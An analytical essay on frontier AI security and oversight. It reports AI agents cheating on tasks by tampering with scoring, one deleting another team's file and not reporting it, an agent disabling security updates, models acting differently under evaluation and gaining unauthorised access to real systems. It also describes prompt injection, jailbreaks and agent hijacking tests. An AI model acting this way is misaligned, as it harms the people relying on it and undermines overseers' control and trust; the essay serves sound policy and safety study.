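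These examples show that ordinary software can be dangerous and unpredictable, but they provide little evidence about whether AI is as easy to repair. Once engineers understood the NGINX flaw, they could change the code and test that the flaw was gone. Despite Rice's theorem, engineers can prove useful properties of particular programs designed with proof in mind, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never help with an attack. Spring and Bawa are more convincing about how to organise testing, because an AI developer can borrow established methods for planning tests, recording results and repeating tests after an update.

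CISA's contribution included cybersecurity expertise for a government task force on testing advanced models. The agency had also begun to receive requests to test the security of large language models.

### Agents and the May 2026 guide

AI agents increase the harm an attacker can do, because an attacker who manipulates one can make it send emails, approve payments or delete files. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six agencies from five countries, including CISA and the NSA, sorted the risks of agents into five categories and illustrated each with a scenario.

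| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is unsafe, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old permissions after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
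| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its designers did not expect, or obeys a malicious request | An insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both |
| Structural | A failure spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents hand vague tasks back and forth until the system strains, and one then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused an error | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide the reason |

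The agencies still say AI security is part of ordinary cybersecurity. But the behaviour category goes beyond the definition that Lai and Spring used in 2023, under which a secure product protects against malicious actors. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that has to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts, with no attacker involved. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

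They mostly recommend containment, which includes giving each agent only the access it needs, having it stop and consult a person when it is uncertain, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet in the same introduction, they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities", so some organisations were evidently already using agents for much riskier tasks than this when the advice was published.

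Customers must also do much of the work. The advice on deployment and operation, including threat modelling, continuous monitoring and strict control of permissions, is mainly for vendors and the organisations that run agents. Some of this is unavoidable, because only a hospital knows which of its records an agent should be able to change. CISA's first principle would still make the developer responsible for an agent's initial permissions. Further joint practices, from October 2026, cover security in AI training and testing.

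### The seven goals of the pledge

In May 2024, CISA turned its principles into something closer to a set of criteria with its *Secure by Design Pledge*. Companies that sign it promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year. The pledge covers enterprise software, including cloud services, so it would cover a frontier model sold to businesses, although none of the goals mentions AI.

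| Goal | For ordinary software | For a frontier model | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers use a second proof of identity to sign in | The same, for every account that can reach the model | Direct |
| Default passwords | Fewer products come with a shared password | Agents start with few permissions | Needs reinterpretation |
| Classes of vulnerability | The company makes a whole type of flaw rarer | The company limits what a manipulated model can do | Needs reinterpretation |
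| Security patches | More customers install fixes | The developer updates the models it hosts | Breaks down for downloaded weights |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Outsiders can test products and report flaws without legal threats | The policy also covers jailbreaks and dangerous behaviour | Direct |
| CVE records | The company publishes accurate records of serious flaws | Records cover the surrounding software | Breaks down for learned behaviour |
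| Evidence of intrusions | Customers get activity logs as part of the basic product | Logs also show prompts, tool use and actions | Direct |

CISA's authentication goal is the easiest to apply to AI models, but it covers a product's users. The logins that matter most at a frontier developer may belong to employees who can copy the model weights, and a company could meet the goal without making those logins more secure. Agents need a different method because they can't confirm a login on a phone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is finished.

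A disclosure policy also works well for AI models if the developer sets its scope widely enough. The pledge asks companies to authorise public testing of their products, provide a way to report flaws, promise not to sue people who follow the policy in good faith, and allow public disclosure. A policy that covered a chatbot's website but banned attempts to jailbreak the model would exclude the research that matters most. Deciding when to publish is harder. Researchers normally hold back the details of a flaw until the company has fixed it, but a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. Publishing it gives attackers a working method, while withholding it leaves customers unaware of the risk. In July 2026, CISA and partners in Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued new guidance on setting up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability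 Disclosure Programs*).

Logs are at least as useful for agents as for ordinary software, since a customer needs to reconstruct what an agent read and did. They are also harder to use, because agents produce very long logs and the entries look legitimate when an attacker acts through a trusted agent. The May 2026 guide therefore recommends that agents be unable to alter logs. When the customer is the attacker, the customer's logs won't help the victim, so the developer has to look for the misuse.

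Hosted models don't come with default passwords, but the purpose of CISA's goal on them still applies because most customers keep the settings they are given. For an agent, the closest equivalent is to start without permission to send messages, spend money or delete files until the customer turns each permission on. Removing a default password barely inconveniences the customer, but an agent with few permissions is less useful on the first day, so the developer has a commercial reason to choose looser defaults. An assessor should therefore check the settings that customers receive.

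### Why a learned behaviour is harder to fix

The pledge's example of a preventable class of vulnerability is SQL injection. If a website builds its database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, an attacker can type part of a command in the box meant for a name, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A company that uses parameterised queries everywhere can eliminate the problem.

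Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it. But David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the database fix has no equivalent here. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. It has no separate channel for data that it must never treat as instructions.

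Developers can train a model to prioritize a recruiter's instructions over any instructions in a CV, or mark the CV as outside material. Both measures make prompt injection harder but don't rule it out. Filters for known phrases are less effective because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is, and advises against using a language model in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

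A workable version of the pledge's goal would instead reduce the damage from a successful attack. David C recommends a rule that gives a model only the privileges of the person whose material it is processing. An email assistant reading a stranger's message could then draft a reply but couldn't make a payment. The stranger might still fool the model but would gain very little. An assessor could test this without finding a successful prompt, by assuming that the attacker controls everything the model writes and checking what the attacker could then reach. The rule makes the assistant less useful, since many customers want one that acts on the emails it reads.

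The pledge does not require developers to attempt any of this. Each company chooses which class of vulnerability to work on, so a frontier developer could truthfully report progress after removing SQL injection vulnerabilities from its billing pages.

Patching a model differs from patching ordinary software for a similar reason. Engineers can read and change the code that determines how ordinary software behaves, but a model's learned behaviour is spread across its weights. When a model gives dangerous help, its developer can train it on more examples of refusal or put a filter in front of it. Training may make the model refuse the reported prompt but not a reworded version, and may also change unrelated answers. The developer can usually show only that attacks succeed less often, so the statistical limits that apply to a rewritten Measure 2.7 apply here too.

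Developers can update a hosted model for every customer at once, an advantage over many traditional software companies. They lose this advantage when they release the weights, because people can keep using the copies they downloaded. People also keep old copies of ordinary software, but most have a reason to install security patches, which protect them. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan attacks has no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

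A CVE record must describe a specific flaw in a specific product, so it is unclear whether a jailbreak that works in thousands of wordings needs one record or thousands. The pledge also requires a record only for critical or high-impact flaws that customers have to patch or that attackers are already exploiting. A developer could therefore fix a serious flaw in a hosted model and publish nothing, provided nobody had exploited it. Ordinary software already strains the catalogue. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the number of records was surging. It also reported that experts doubted CISA's plan to improve the records' quality, partly because the plan did not address the identifiers that show which software a flaw affects. The pledge asks companies to supply these identifiers.

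The comparison with software flaws does not hold for some harmful capabilities. A flaw makes a product do something its maker did not intend, but many customers pay for a model's ability to find weaknesses in code. That ability is useful both for fixing the weaknesses and for exploiting them, so the developer can't remove it without making the model worse for defenders as well as attackers. The developer can decide who gets access, what the model will do for them, and how closely to watch for misuse, but CISA's three principles include no thresholds for these decisions.

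### Proposals to extend the principles

CISA asked for public comment on its secure-by-design guidance, including how it should apply to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded in February 2024. It accepted that AI is software but argued that the existing principles did not cover some of AI's security problems. Its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) set out four aims: protecting advanced models from theft and manipulation, preventing their use in cyberattacks, setting stricter requirements for AI in cyber-defence, and standardising technical terms.

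To prevent cyberattacks, the institute would extend the principles to make AI developers responsible for people their customers might attack, as well as for the customers themselves. It also saw the theft of a model's weights as a route to such attacks.

To enforce these aims, the institute proposed several duties:

- Developers would register large training runs and check who their customers were, much as banks do.
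- Potentially dangerous systems would need a licence before deployment, which would depend on an independent audit.
- Developers would face strict liability when their systems caused or facilitated harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

These proposals would add outside checks and a consequence for failure, both of which the pledge lacks. Most would probably need new legislation. Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to take care, but courts would have to decide how much a model had contributed to the harm. For example, a coding assistant that fixed one line of an attacker's program contributed much less than a model that planned and carried out the attack.

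The institute's technical proposal was more ambitious. It drew on a 2023 paper by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A developer would write a formal specification of what a program may do. The program would come with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. If this worked, forbidden actions would be impossible rather than just unlikely.

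This approach suits precise requirements, such as a program never writing outside its own area of memory. "Never help with a cyberattack" is much harder to specify, because the same code can test a company's defences with permission or break into its systems without it. Even if an AI system could find every necessary proof, someone would still have to write a specification that covers the harm. The paper described how such systems might work but did not present a frontier model that met a safety specification, so the institute overstated the research by calling it a proof of concept.

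### The case for ordinary engineering first

Lai and Spring, both on CISA's staff, had already given a reason to concentrate on simpler work. They argued that AI engineers had avoided established security practices and built up too much technical debt, meaning shortcuts that take more work to fix later. In their view, people debating guardrails often overlook these everyday failings.

AI has since made the everyday failings more dangerous. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) says that the defects AI tools now find in software have often been there for years and belong to the classes that were most common 20 years ago. An attacker could use a capable model to look for such defects in a frontier developer's systems, then exploit one to steal the model weights.

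CISA's order of priorities is sound for theft and intrusion. It is much weaker for misuse by paying customers and for prompt injection, which can arrive in an ordinary email and succeed on a fully patched computer. Lai and Spring were writing mainly about models that classified images or made predictions, where an attacker could achieve the same result by breaking into the computer or by fooling the model. With an agent that reads email and can make payments, fooling the model may be easier than breaking into the computer.

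### What the pledge achieved

CISA announced the pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* now lists 267, including other companies that sell AI products or services, such as IBM, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Whether a company has signed is weak evidence of how secure it is, because signers promise only to try to meet the seven goals, and a company can meet them all without signing.

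Some signers published specific results. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, from November 2024, five companies described their first six months:

- AWS said that nearly 700,000 customers had begun using multi-factor authentication since April 2024. It did not say what share of its customers this was.
- Okta, which sells login systems, said that 91% of administrators used multi-factor authentication, against its own target of 100%.
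- Microsoft had begun publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers had nothing to install. This went beyond the pledge.
- Fortinet, a security company, turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said that more customers were installing patches, without giving a figure.
- Sophos, another security company, said it had met the core requirements of all seven goals.

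These are real improvements, but it's hard to know how many of them the pledge caused. AWS's count began the month before it signed, and on the day it signed, the company said it was already "well aligned" with the goals. Fortinet had also met many of the goals beforehand. Nobody compared signers with similar companies that had not signed. Some later reporting measured effort instead of how much safer products became. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* cites an April 2025 report in which Microsoft counted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on security for 11 months.

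Most signers published less. In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped run the programme, counted about 15 reports with concrete, measurable progress when the pledge had 248 signers. The first one-year deadline was still six months away, and he said the results had exceeded expectations. But CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from only ten companies, fewer than 4% of those on its list of signers. The page is incomplete. Okta and Sophos described their progress publicly but don't appear on it, so a customer who treated a company's absence as a sign of a broken pledge would wrongly suspect some signers.

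The pledge is also weak on checking and consequences. Companies choose their own evidence, which can be a blog post, and CISA does not verify it. A company that makes no measurable progress is only encouraged to tell CISA what it tried. Cable said CISA would not remove such companies from the list, so that the public could see who had failed to report. CISA planned to have a civil-society organisation review progress independently, because it did not want to both organise the pledge and judge the results. Cable thought the goals on CVE records and disclosure policies would be the easiest to measure from outside. For default passwords and classes of vulnerability, CISA would have to rely on what companies published.

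Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led CISA's secure-by-design work, then announced their resignations in April 2025, as the Trump administration was cutting the agency's staff. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reported that companies had been urging CISA to scale back the campaign. The CVE programme nearly lost its funding the same month, before CISA extended the contract by about 11 months. In October 2026, CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

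On 9 November 2026, Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. They blame the industry's incentives, which reward companies for releasing products quickly and leave customers to deal with the defects. They consider advice to install updates faster, or to use AI against AI, reasonable but insufficient, because customers would still have to handle defects they didn't create. The institute plans to measure the state of software security and to work on market forces and public policy, which a voluntary pledge could influence only indirectly. In one of its first policy submissions, it asked NIST to make software makers accountable for the quality of their vulnerability records.

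## Grading developers' safety frameworks against risk-management criteria

CISA let the companies that signed its pledge choose their own evidence, and it did not grade what they published. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has graded frontier developers on a similar promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. All twelve companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and six others that made the same promise had published nothing. Laws in the EU and California now refer to these frameworks, so it is more important to know what they commit a company to do.

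### How the grading works

The criteria do not come from the AI RMF. Stelling and colleagues took them from an earlier proposal, by Campos and others, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions:

- *Risk identification.* The company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation.* It states how much risk it will accept and turns that into thresholds it can measure.
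- *Risk treatment.* It commits to specific protections against theft, misuse and loss of control, and keeps checking that they work.
- *Risk governance.* It decides who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits them and what the public learns.

Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one with decent information but important gaps gets 50%. Firm commitments score higher than vague ones, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one, and gave each dimension a quarter of the total. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can see where it lost marks and dispute the scoring.

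Criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, requires that "risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks". A framework has to state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it can describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

Meta got the highest mark, 75%, because its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but did not specify a risk tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words.

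Meta's 75% looks generous, because a list of outcomes to prevent does not specify how likely one of them may become before the company stops. The next criterion covers this by requiring a tolerance that combines severity and probability, and no company scored more than 10% on it. Almost every company scored zero on explaining how it had set its tolerance. After averaging these scores, the researchers gave Meta 22% for setting a tolerance, the highest of the twelve companies.

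The AI RMF also calls for organisations to define a risk tolerance, but a company can keep it private, and SaferAI deducts marks for that. Criterion 2.1.1.1 is still a process criterion, so a company that declared it would accept 10,000 deaths a year in every area would fully meet its wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good.

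### The scores

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
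| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

These are low scores against a deliberately high standard. The researchers wanted to know how far frontier developers are behind industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it does a third of what is feasible today.

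The highest score for risk analysis and evaluation was 28%, lower than the top score in any other dimension. Under these criteria, a company should set thresholds in pairs, one for how dangerous a model has become and one for how good the protections must then be. For example, a company might require that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed if a model can carry out a network attack that would take a professional a week. If the company can't meet the second threshold, it should pause.

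No company scored above 10% for measurable thresholds on its safeguards against misuse, so the hypothetical version of Measure 2.7, which limits successful attacks, would have been stricter than anything these twelve companies had promised. Commitments to pause scored a little higher, with four companies at 50%, but they had large exceptions. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses that let them consider their competitors' practices, and Anthropic's allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer released similar capabilities without them. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

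All twelve companies also scored 10% or less on finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Every company scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

### What a company could score by copying its rivals

A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median, according to Stelling and colleagues. At least one company has already published each of these commitments, which answers the complaint that the standard is unrealistic. Companies have the most to gain from copying one another on governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

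The 51% figure is almost certainly too low. It includes a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation (30% elsewhere in the study), which is OpenAI's own score in that dimension. But OpenAI would exceed that ceiling if it matched G42 on describing how secure a model has to be against theft, where G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%. A plain average of the top scores reported for this dimension is a little over 40%. Using that average would raise the overall figure to about 54%, though the study's own weights would give a somewhat different answer.

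### How much the weights matter

The weights are a matter of judgment, and readers can use the published scores to test others. Anthropic is one point ahead of OpenAI, entirely because of its stronger scores for governance and treatment. If identification and analysis counted for 30% each and the other two for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%. If governance didn't count at all, G42 would fall from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is another reason for some caution about G42's third place.

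The gap between the top two and the rest is much more robust. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other eleven companies in every dimension, so it would stay ahead of those nine under any weighting. G42 could overtake it only if governance made up more than three-quarters of the total weight. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI had published the most complete frameworks by these criteria, but not that one of them was better than the other or that the order of the companies in the middle means much.

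Averaging lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which is a bigger problem than how the scores are weighted. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall. xAI's score included 5% for treatment, with 0% for its measures against theft, where it had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A developer whose model weights are easy to steal has a serious problem however well it describes its risks. A grading scheme used to make decisions would need minimum scores on essential items as well as an average.

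### What the text of a framework leaves out

This method scores companies on their policy documents, so a company with a detailed document will score well even if its follow-through is poor, and careful staff will not make up for a short one. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results. Its draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

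Assessors who look at other evidence reach different rankings. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers what companies do, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

Grades can also become outdated when developers revise their frameworks. SaferAI's 2025 grade for Anthropic covered version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the grade is weak evidence about the company now. One critic, Nathan Calvin, says version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the exchange.

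SaferAI cannot penalize companies for low scores either. It relies on companies caring about their reputations, and a company that cares can improve its score by editing its framework document.

### Reviewing the evidence behind a claim

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried a slower method, examining the reasons behind a company's claim that its models are safe.

Anthropic publishes such claims in its risk reports. In the second, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it assesses whether misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. It bases its answer on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from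 misalignment missed in particular situations. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

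The reason a developer's risk is low is far more informative than a score. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, that conclusion gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the developer keeps all its commitments. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. Someone grading the company's framework could not tell how much of the case for low risk depended on the models' limited capabilities.

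In May, METR (2026) had already reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the section of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

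Preparing evidence for an outsider can also turn up things the company missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The following month, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a set the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

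The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the argument was coherent but couldn't inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### Access terms for outside evaluators

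An evaluator's access and right to publish therefore matter as much as the criteria. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

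OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit the summary |
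| METR's review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto or redact |
| Anthropic's new terms for METR, October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The September terms are from METR (2026). In six weeks, Anthropic went from editing METR's text to giving up its veto.

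Some redaction is unavoidable, because a report on how to get around a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to do so. But readers can't tell whether material was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment. One term of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, helps with this by giving METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the missing material.

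That review also shows what deeper access can add. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July. The public report said that Anthropic's research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the private version that the factor might be more than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version would have had little idea that the estimate was so close to two.

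Delays can do as much damage as redactions, because a warning published a month after a model's release is too late to affect the decision to release it. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

This dependence on the company's goodwill is the main objection to the arrangement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied in September that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has since given METR better terms, but it still decides whether to offer them, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

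Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Even an evaluator with full access would have to rely largely on judgment, which outsiders can't check if the evidence stays private. Access therefore informs METR but only partly solves the problem of informing everyone else.

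### One company, two very different models

A developer's safety framework covers all of its frontier models, so they all share the framework's grade, even though their behaviour can be very different. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

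Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios and keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

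The 55-point gap between the two Google models is too large to be due to sampling chance. Even if each scenario counted as a single observation, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 percentage points. Smaller gaps are less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance under the same cautious assumption.

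So a customer choosing between Neon and Flash could not have learned from SaferAI's 20% score for Google DeepMind that Flash cheats nearly eight times as often. The comparison can't show that Google did better safety work on Neon, because the two models belong to different generations and Google's Flash models are generally built to be fast and cheap. Neon may cheat less because Google trained it not to, because it is better at the tasks and can complete more of them without cheating, or because it more often recognises a test.

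The rates also depend on how evaluators set up the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity challenges. Overall cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure, though four models cheated more under instructions of this kind. Gray Swan's 8.0% and Kouremetis's 8.5% are therefore not comparable, and neither is a forecast of what a model will do at a particular company.

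Catastrophic risk depends not only on whether a model cheats on tasks but also on what it is capable of, what people let it control and whether anyone is watching. A weak model that cheats clumsily in most runs may be less dangerous than a very capable one that cheats in 0.8% of them. But the rate is still relevant to larger risks. Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

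## NIST's own tests of frontier models

Anyone can test a model whose weights are free to download, whereas METR needs a company's permission to study its internal systems. NIST has published tests of several such downloadable models through CAISI, its centre for testing AI models. In these tests, CAISI rather than the developer carries out the AI RMF's Measure function and chooses the questions. The results are specific and often unflattering, but none of the reports sets a minimum score.

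### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

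After it was renamed, the centre was expected to move from AI safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI is independent of the companies it tests, but not of the White House. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lost the job of director after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

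### The DeepSeek evaluation

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. On 30 September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave results for R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

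| Subject | Main result |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those using US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, and the US models 8% |
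| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Agent hijacking is prompt injection aimed at an AI agent. CAISI had tested for it earlier with AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Because the agent's tools are simulated, evaluators can observe it following an attacker's instructions without anyone being harmed. In the DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

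These are serious weaknesses, and the other two DeepSeek models were less secure than R1-0528. But the announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. An agent that is 12 times more likely to obey an attacker might obey in 12% of attempts when the comparison agent obeys in 1%, or in 96% when the comparison agent obeys in 8%, and a customer would treat these cases very differently.

The jailbreaking result includes both rates. At the American models' rate of 8%, about 24 of 300 malicious requests would succeed, so those models would also fail a limit as strict as the one in the hypothetical version of Measure 2.7, which allows no successes in 300 attempts. They look safe here mainly because DeepSeek's models did so much worse.

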